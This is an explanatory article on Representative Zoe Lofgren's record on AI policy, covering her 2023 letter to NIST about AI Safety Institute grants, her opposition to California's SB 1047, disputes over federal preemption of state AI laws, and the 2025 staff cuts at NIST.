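# Zoe Lofgren on AI Safety and NIST as Ranking Member of the House Science Committee

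## Lofgren's role and the 2023 letter on AI Safety Institute grants

Zoe Lofgren is a California Democrat who has served 31 years in the US House of Representatives, for a district that includes part of Silicon Valley. Since 2023 she has been the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The Democrats won the House in November 2026, and she is now in line to chair the committee, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026). The committee oversees almost all federal research. Its work on artificial intelligence largely involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

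A ranking member has a staff and a platform but little formal power. She can write to agencies, issue statements, introduce bills and offer amendments at a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair, who comes from the majority, decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it takes up. The majority also controls subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. In December 2025, for instance, Lofgren and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat and the ranking member of the research subcommittee, wrote a letter about money that Congress had appropriated for a semiconductor manufacturing institute (Lofgren and Stevens 2025). No Republican signed the letter, which ended by asking for a staff briefing that the two members had no power to compel.

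The Science Committee writes authorizations, which are laws that establish a federal body or program and may cap its funding. The money comes from appropriations, which are separate laws that a different committee writes. Congress can authorize a program without funding it. It can also fund a body that no authorization has established, such as the AI Safety Institute.

NIST, a Commerce Department agency more than 120 years old, develops measurements, standards and technical guidance, most of it voluntary. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave NIST new AI tasks. Within days, around the time of an international AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced AI models and develop guidance on their risks. The institute later signed agreements with the AI companies Anthropic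 and OpenAI for joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and dangers, according to NIST. In June 2025 it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What the committee had learned

The new institute also planned to pay outside researchers, which led to the letter. On November 2, 2023, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. They described no competition for the grants, and NIST had not posted a notice of a funding opportunity. This account comes from Heather Vaughan, spokeswoman for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

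Also on November 2, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2023) inviting organizations to send letters of interest in joining the institute's research consortium. The lawmakers later contrasted that public call with the grants. According to Vaughan, their concern grew when NIST did not mention the grants at a public listening session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

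Three days after that briefing, Lofgren and Lucas wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The leaders of two subcommittees also signed, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office. Stevens and Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, led the research and technology subcommittee. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the investigations and oversight subcommittee. The Republican signatures made the letter harder to ignore than one from the minority alone, because a chairman who gets no answer can call a hearing.

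The complaint about competition concerns how agencies choose grant recipients. An agency that holds a competition publishes what it wants and how it will judge proposals, so that rivals can apply and reviewers can compare them. If it picks recipients in private, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose them on merit. The risk of favoritism is greater in a small field, such as AI safety in 2023, where likely applicants and the officials who might fund them often knew one another.

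Politico called NIST "notoriously resource-strapped" and judged that it would almost certainly need outside help to carry out Biden's order. The signers still did not accept haste as a reason. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" and that developing sound tests of trustworthiness for successive generations of language models could take years.

They also criticized the researchers NIST might fund. They wrote that findings in AI safety are "often self-referential" and have not been revised in response to criticism from subject experts, and that researchers disagree about the field's scope, categories and definitions. Some outside groups, they wrote, "hide behind secrecy" or "fail to provide evidence of their claims". Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reports that they also worried about evaluation methods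 that lack validity, meaning tests that do not measure what their designers think they do.

The signers wanted NIST to hold AI safety grantees to the same standards of scientific and methodological quality as other federally funded researchers. They praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI and did not tell it to drop the two grants. They asked only for a staff briefing on the institute's process and use of funds.

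The letter makes a broad charge against a whole field, but most of its evidence is in the footnotes. Two of those footnotes concern well-known research, and neither supports the letter as well as the signers implied.

### The "Mirage" footnote

The first concerns *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers on OpenAI's model GPT-4. The signers wrote that *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* refutes it, but that paper is about a different question.

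In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. If that happens often, it matters for safety, since a bigger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning. Three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, disputed this claim in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, where they argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers.

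Suppose a model adds numbers whose sum has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability p, which rises steadily as models grow. If the researcher gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is roughly p⁵. At p = 0.5, the model succeeds about 3% of the time and seems unable to add. Its success rate rises to 33% at p = 0.8 and 77% at p = 0.95. If the researcher counts wrong digits instead, the score is 5(1 − p), which falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The underlying improvement is the same, but only the all-or-nothing score makes the ability seem to appear suddenly.

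Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two arithmetic tasks. The jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit, and also under all-or-nothing scoring when they used enough test questions to detect the small models' rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, at most 5 of 39 scoring methods showed any sign of emergence, and two methods accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed by hand. The researchers then produced artificial "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

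None of this refutes *Sparks*, which is about GPT-4. The GPT models that the Stanford group tested had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and GPT-4 was not among them. The group also did not cite *Sparks*. More importantly, they asked whether abilities arrive suddenly as models grow, while the title of *Sparks* makes a claim about how general one model's intelligence had become. Abilities could improve smoothly and still end up very general. Schaeffer accepted this in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that artificial general intelligence might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

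In the paper's limitations section, Schaeffer and colleagues said that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but denied claiming that language models cannot display such abilities.

Other researchers dispute even that narrower result. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, has argued that all-or-nothing scoring is right for arithmetic because only the exact answer matters. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the Stanford group could not predict which scores would show a jump, or when, so the jumps are still surprising to anyone who cares about those scores.

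The footnote would have supported a narrower claim. The Stanford paper is good evidence that a careless choice of measure can produce a dramatic finding, and the signers were right to worry about that in research NIST might fund. But they were wrong to call the paper a refutation of *Sparks*, an awkward mistake in a letter about scientific rigor. Lofgren made the same scientific argument again in 2024, when she opposed a California AI safety bill.

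### The RAND footnote

The other footnote concerns an October 2023 report from the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government. The report presented early results from a project on whether language models could help someone plan a biological attack. According to Politico, the signers listed it as a worrying example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

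In an updated version of the Politico story, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), RAND spokeswoman Erin Dick replied that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that the report had passed the same quality checks as every RAND report, including peer review. The two sides may have meant different things by "peer review". RAND organizes its own reviews, while in academic peer review a journal or conference usually picks the referees and can reject the work, so a report can pass RAND's review without going through the academic kind. Still, readers of the letter could easily have concluded that nobody had reviewed the report at all, and RAND's complaint was fair on that point.

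The October report was also a weak example of overclaiming, because RAND's summary, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, describes the findings as preliminary. The researchers found that AI "can generate concerning text" but left its practical effect on an attack to future research.

That research, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), was published in January 2024, a month after the letter. It used a red-team exercise, in which people play the attackers. Walsh (2024) describes the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fifteen teams of three each planned an attack under one of four scenarios. All the teams had internet access, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Outside experts scored the plans and judged none likely to succeed. There was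 no statistically significant difference in scores between teams with and without a chatbot.

The research that the signers cited as a concern ended in a reassuring result about the models of summer 2023, but that result was not necessarily solid. Walsh noted that with so few teams, only a large difference could have reached statistical significance. The researchers did not name the chatbots, so nobody else could repeat the test on the same models. Because some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, the researchers also added a group of people with long experience of language models partway through. That group scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, and the researchers concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND's public summary said that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack, which Walsh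 thought may have overstated the findings because the study measured only planning.

A small sample and a method that others cannot check are the kinds of weakness the signers had complained about in general terms. They would have had a better case against the January report than against the one they cited. RAND's view also changed as models improved. Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons.

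### The expected recipient and the fate of the grants

The letter does not name the grant recipients, but two unnamed people, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of the two groups. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny it, and Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment. NIST would not say whether its staff had named RAND in the November briefing. The claim therefore rests on those two sources, although the RAND footnote in a letter about grants makes it easier to believe. Nobody has publicly identified the second group.

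The same two people also gave a motive, saying that lawmakers and committee staff disliked the choice of RAND because of its ties to Open Philanthropy and its growing attention to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into preventing catastrophes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and a second gift added $10.5 million. Matheny also sat on a trust with the power to choose part of Anthropic's board, as VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* noted. Critics of the movement told Politico that it exaggerates catastrophic risk,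 and that its links to leading AI companies could help those companies against competitors or draw regulators away from present harms.

The policy professional objected that the existential-risk community "does not meet measurement science" because it uses no benchmarks. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, similarly read the letter as a sign that Congress was beginning to notice ideological views "wrapped up in scientific language".

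Some of the signers may well have thought that, but their stated objections were to a missing competition and weak research methods. Both objections would stand even if RAND had taken no money from Moskovitz. No signer is on record in these accounts attacking effective altruism, and Lofgren's office passed up the chance to do so. There was similar unease inside NIST. Walsh wrote that in early 2024 employees reportedly objected to the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about existential risk, to a senior post at the institute, because they feared for the agency's objectivity.

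In September 2024, Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked RAND in more openly political terms than the House letter had. In a letter to Matheny, he tied RAND's role in drafting Biden's order to a supposed plan to censor Americans. He demanded a list of every federal grant and contract RAND had received for work on AI or misinformation since January 2021. He repeated very little of the House letter's argument.

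In response to the House letter, a NIST spokesperson told Politico that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". If Vaughan's account of November 2 is right, NIST had gone from intending to fund two particular groups to being undecided within about seven weeks, and the signers had got much of what they wanted. The spokesperson's statement appears to be the last public record of the two grants, and it is unclear whether NIST dropped them, opened them to competition or made them later under another heading.

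Lofgren supported more funding for the institute. In February 2024, she joined a letter led by Stevens and Obernolte that asked the House Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Haley Stevens's office. Three of the six people who had criticized NIST in December backed the letter. Four senators had made the same request in January. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Joins Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation and to support the consortium and a joint research center.

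Appropriators allowed the institute up to $10 million a year while cutting NIST's overall budget, according to Public Knowledge and its coalition partners (2025). In March 2024, NIST requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, but a stopgap law instead extended the existing arrangement through September 2025. In Public Knowledge's *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*, more than 60 universities, companies and nonprofits urged Congress to authorize the institute before the session ended, but the session closed in January 2025 without an authorization. When Donald Trump returned to the White House that month, no statute required his administration to keep the institute.

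## State AI laws: from opposing SB 1047 to opposing Trump's order

In 2024, while the AI Safety Institute still had no basis in statute, California's legislature considered a bill that would have required some safety testing by law. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause "critical harm", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and take reasonable care to reduce the danger. They would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety,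 the attorney general could have held its developer liable. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

Lofgren says she rarely comments on state bills. She opposed this one in three letters in less than two weeks.

### The letter to Wiener

On August 7, 2024, Lofgren wrote to Wiener as ranking member of the Science Committee, asking that the legislature set SB 1047 aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied four days later that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He also disputed her remark that the bill was moving quickly. He had published an outline in September 2023, and the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote.

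She objected mainly that the science was not ready, much as she had told NIST in 2023. She wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist, and that it based liability on that guidance. No standardized test allowed developers to determine with confidence whether a model was capable of critical harm.

Wiener pointed to a detailed draft on misuse risks that NIST issued in July 2024, and to testing commitments that the largest developers had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, went further in *Setting the Record Straight*, writing that the bill did not make NIST's guidance mandatory and asked only for "reasonable care".

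Lofgren was right that NIST had no final guidance, as Wiener conceded. But a duty of reasonable care can work without a finished standard, as it routinely does in negligence cases, where what counts as careful changes as knowledge in a field grows. The drawback is that a company may not learn whether its tests were good enough until it is in court. That uncertainty is a real objection to the bill, but a weaker one than the claim that it forced companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist.

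Lofgren also objected that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener replied that the bill was about weapons and cyberattacks, whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios, and that California handles the problems she raised in separate bills. He listed nine others then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. He answered the charge of neglect well, but did not settle whether the catastrophic risks were real enough to justify their own law.

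### The evidence on catastrophic misuse

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, citing a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in a footnote. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk open models add beyond existing technology such as web search. This supports her statement that there was little evidence, but it does not show that the risk is small.

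Wiener's evidence in 2024 was mostly expert judgment. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a concern. RAND's red-team exercise of January 2024, the best-known experiment at the time, supported Lofgren's position because it found no significant advantage for teams with a chatbot.

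That changed in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. RAND's researchers also dropped their earlier reassurance that year. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that models had become better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

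By June 2026 the concern had reached both parties in Washington. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Hendrix that Anthropic's Mythos model had just demonstrated "enormous risk" (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Days before Trahan published an AI bill that month, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models. These political reactions add little to the measurements, but they show how far official opinion had moved.

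None of the 2025 findings involved an actual mass-casualty attack. A model can also beat experts on a test without giving an amateur the equipment, materials and practical skill that a weapon requires. Lofgren's sentence has held up better strictly as a claim about past harm than as an argument against SB 1047. The bill was meant to prevent a first catastrophe, so the lack of a previous one was never a strong argument against it. In August 2024 she could fairly say that nobody had shown models to be much help to an attacker, but a year later the developers themselves were no longer willing to rely on that.

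### Open models and companies leaving California

Lofgren wrote that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because SB 1047 would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused one. Small companies that build on larger firms' free models would then lose out, she argued. She also objected to "kill switches", arguing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system its developer could turn off at any time. In support, she cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

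Lofgren was wrong about the kill switch. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer released the model openly. The Los Angeles Times described the final bill the same way.

Lofgren had a point that liability would give developers an incentive to keep their models closed. Gandhi pointed out that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining an open model. By implication, the original developer would stay responsible for changes that cost less, and a malicious user may not need to spend that much to strip out a model's safeguards. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also worried that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable for what another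 party did with the model. The duty of reasonable care would have limited that exposure without removing it.

Finally, she warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Meta, which had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters. He wrote that people had also wrongly predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law. His response answers the concern about relocation but is less relevant to withholding a product, which is what Meta had done. Gandhi, however, doubted that any large developer would give up the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid a modest compliance cost.

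### The letters to Newsom and Rivas

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa signed with her. According to Roll Call, they repeated the arguments about immature science and hypothetical risks and predicted "very little public safety benefit". They also raised privacy, arguing that a developer cannot guarantee what users will do with a model without intruding on those users' rights.

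An Assembly committee then amended the bill substantially. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker, that the bill's author had made "great improvements", including new public reporting requirements, but that the Assembly should still reject it. They backed the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but noted that it was unclear who would pay for the computing. They also repeated the mistake from the 2023 letter to NIST, writing that the Stanford "Mirage" paper had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence".

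In their new arguments, they questioned whether state regulation could work at all. If California restricted an open model, somebody could release it in another state and Californians could download it. They wrote that the country should instead have federal controls on the physical tools people need to make weapons. This is a better argument than the one about missing evidence, because it holds however capable models become. But such controls would not help against cyberattacks, which need no laboratory and which Wiener had named as one of the bill's main concerns.

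Lofgren and Eshoo had often defended California's laws against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and gave privacy and clean air as examples. But they wrote that state legislatures at times "should defer to the federal legislative efforts", including on the subjects of SB 1047. They were concerned about innovation and the country's lead over China, and noted that only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with other countries.

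Wiener had already objected to this kind of deference in his August 11 reply. He wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of floppy disks, apart from the TikTok ban. Gandhi told the House members that if they thought a state law was inappropriate, they could write a federal one to preempt it. Lofgren and Eshoo had cited hearings, research programs and a 2020 law on AI research, but none of these required developers to test models before releasing them.

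### The veto

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. His view of the evidence was close to Lofgren's, but he disagreed with her about the role of the states. "California will not abandon its responsibility," he wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), adding that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

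Lofgren praised Newsom's veto the same day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should set them. She said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Google and Mozilla had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to know how much the House members' letters influenced Newsom.

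In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Sen. Scott Wiener took the opposite view of Congress, saying that it was paralyzed and that the veto left powerful companies with "no binding restrictions." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, tried to get Lofgren and her colleagues to act on the parts of the bill they had liked. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes a letter in which the group's president, Brad Carson, urged them to pass whistleblower protections in Congress.

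### Preemption under Trump

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws into H.R. 1, their main budget bill, with no federal rules to replace those laws. On June 5, Doris Matsui led a group of California members in a letter asking the Senate to remove it. Her office's announcement, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), does not list the signers, so it does not show whether Lofgren signed. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

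At a hearing on September 18, 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), Lofgren said that Wiener's bill had "overreached in the national security effort" and that some matters belong to the states and others to the federal government. But she called it "problematic" to preempt state laws "while we have nothing put together now". She wanted the House to revive its bipartisan AI task force, which had lapsed with the previous Congress, so that members could work out national standards. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairing the hearing, agreed that preemption without a solution would not be well received.

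Republicans then considered putting a moratorium into the annual defense bill, and reports spread that Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws. Matsui organized another letter, dated November 26, opposing both. Khanna and Bera, who had opposed SB 1047 with Lofgren, signed it (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Lofgren did not, but her missing signature is weak evidence of her position, because she attacked the order as soon as Trump issued it two weeks later.

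Trump's order aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). It directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. At a hearing covered by ArcaMax, a White House official said the order exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and states' own AI purchases. Lofgren called the order unlawful. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), she said that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties in Congress to "debate and pass a federal standard".

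She returned to the order at a Science subcommittee hearing on January 14, 2026, and called it unconstitutional because it let the administration, rather than Congress or the states, decide which state laws were too burdensome. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Lofgren, 2026), her prepared text, includes the line "In the absence of a Federal framework, we should be encouraging states to experiment". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), which records her spoken remarks, does not contain that line. She told the hearing that Congress should not preempt the states while doing nothing itself. She also defended the veto more firmly than in her prepared text, describing the vetoed legislation as "beyond the scope of what a state should do".

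### The Great American AI Act draft

By then Lofgren had a formal part in writing her party's AI policy. On December 9, 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, became ex officio co-chairs because of their committee posts (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025).

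The commission got a proposal to judge on June 4, 2026, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had signed the 2023 NIST letter with Lofgren, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI models after release, and their general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights would stay in force. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would face federal transparency rules and independent audits. Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard was just a moratorium, and that she would not support one.

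The commission, which Lofgren helps lead, rejected the draft the same day. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *Statement* (2026), on Gottheimer's website, is in the name of the whole commission. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), on Lieu's website, attributes the same words to Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer. Neither version names Lofgren, so they do not establish that she personally opposed the draft.

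Not all of her 2024 allies sided with the commission. Scott Peters, who had signed the letter to Newsom, helped release the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lieu objected partly to the terms of the bargain, saying in an interview posted by his office that preemption of this kind needed a very strong federal standard. Columbia Gorge News reported that he had also promised the commission would propose its own framework by the end of 2026.

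### Whether her positions fit together

In August 2024, Lofgren wanted California to defer to Congress, but by January 2026 she was defending the states against Trump's order. The US had no federal framework for AI at either time.

Much of this is consistent. Lofgren and Eshoo asked for deference only on "the subjects covered in SB 1047", which were catastrophic risks from the largest models, and reminded Rivas that they had fought preemption on other subjects. Lofgren made the same distinction in September 2025 and again in January 2026, when she still thought the veto was right. Asking one legislature to vote down one bill is also very different from letting a president punish every state whose AI laws he dislikes. Opposing SB 1047 is compatible with thinking that Trump had no authority to override a law like it.

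Lofgren's positions in 2024 and 2026 conflict on whether states should wait for Congress. In 2024 she asked California to hold off because of federal "efforts," even though Wiener told her that those efforts had produced no binding rules. In prepared remarks in 2026, she argued that states should experiment until a federal framework exists, and she didn't limit the subjects they could address. Under that rule, she could still have called SB 1047 badly designed in August 2024, but she could not have told California to wait for Congress.

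The most likely explanation is that she lost confidence in Washington. When she praised the veto, Biden's order was in force, the AI Safety Institute was new and the House had a bipartisan task force. By December 2025 the task force was gone and she was describing House Republicans as "largely MIA" on AI. That would be a reasonable change of mind, although she has not called it one. These developments also support Wiener's warning about Congress more than Lofgren's assurance that Congress was "moving".

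It is unclear whether she would now let a state regulate the development of frontier models. California has done so since September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. Lofgren did not mention SB 53 in her statement on Trump's order or in her remarks at either hearing.

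## The 2025 NIST cuts and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal, but most of its staff were probationary employees. These are federal workers in the first year or two of a position, including those recently promoted, and they have weaker protection against dismissal. That made the institute an easy target for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative.

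### How many people NIST lost

On February 19, 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Many of the others worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor factories and research. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so the plan would have removed about one in seven.

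Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", and Fortune called it "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported more cautiously that some employees had received verbal notices, that officials had not made a final decision, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts".

The dismissals that followed were much smaller. On March 3 the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices, and Axios reported that none were technical staff. Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) noted that a federal court in California had just ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to fire people. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the AI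 Safety Institute had "so far been spared" and credited pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise.

Firings were only a small part of NIST's staff losses in 2025. More than 700 people left that year and the workforce shrank by 17%, according to Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*. Only about 80 of them used the deferred resignation program, which paid full salary until the end of September to employees who resigned, or until December to those eligible to retire. Roughly 550 others left without being fired or using that program. Some took the early retirement and buyout offers that Cybersecurity Dive described in spring 2025. Zhang cautions that the personnel data may not yet include everyone who accepted deferred resignation.

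Nobody has published a count of the AI staff who left. The institute's director left in early February, before the firings, and reporting from March suggests that few or none of its staff were fired. The nearest figure is for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI standards, cybersecurity and encryption. Its director, Kevin Stine, said in early 2026 that it had lost about 89 people in a year, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). However, most of the laboratory's work is not AI testing, and the institute is a separate part of NIST.

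The administration also considered a larger cut, of as much as 20% of the whole Commerce Department, which would have required a reduction in force, the formal procedure for laying off agency staff. During the government shutdown in October 2025, the Commerce, Energy and Health departments together issued around 1,300 layoff notices, which a court and then Congress blocked until mid-February. Zhang found no completed reduction in force at NIST in 2025. The agency still came close to the 20% target, almost entirely through people leaving.

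### The administration's reasons

Trump's executive order of February 11 aimed to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity" in government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). Two weeks later Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to plan how to deliver their legally required functions most efficiently. The AI Safety Institute fit that standard poorly because no law required it. The White House also proposed cutting $325 million from NIST's $1.2 billion budget, saying that the agency's environmental research grants "advance a radical climate agenda".

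An agency with limited money has to set priorities, and Stine said the losses were "forcing a very focused discussion" about them. But the March firings did not reflect such priorities. Managers dismissed people because they were new and easy to remove, regardless of what they worked on or how well they did it. Technology trade groups, which the administration might have expected to favor a smaller agency, also objected. A coalition including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that shrinking NIST would weaken the American AI industry's ability to lead.

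### Lofgren's first three letters

Lofgren sent her first letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on February 18, the day before the reports about NIST. Gabe Amo and Haley Stevens, the senior Democrats on two of the committee's subcommittees, also signed it. They asked Lutnick to protect employees whose work matters for public safety and national security (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025). They wrote mostly about weather forecasting at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency. They mentioned NIST only in a list of what the committee oversees, and they asked no questions and set no deadline.

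The February 25 letter dealt directly with NIST. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, signed it with Stevens and Lofgren. According to Fortnam's *House China panel's top Democrat raises concerns over NIST layoffs* (2025), he cited Bloomberg's report of up to 500 firings. The three warned Lutnick that firing that many people would undermine the CHIPS Act and the country's ability to compete with China. This is the only one of Lofgren's letters that could have affected how many people the department fired on March 3. It may have been part of the congressional pushback that Axios mentioned without naming members.

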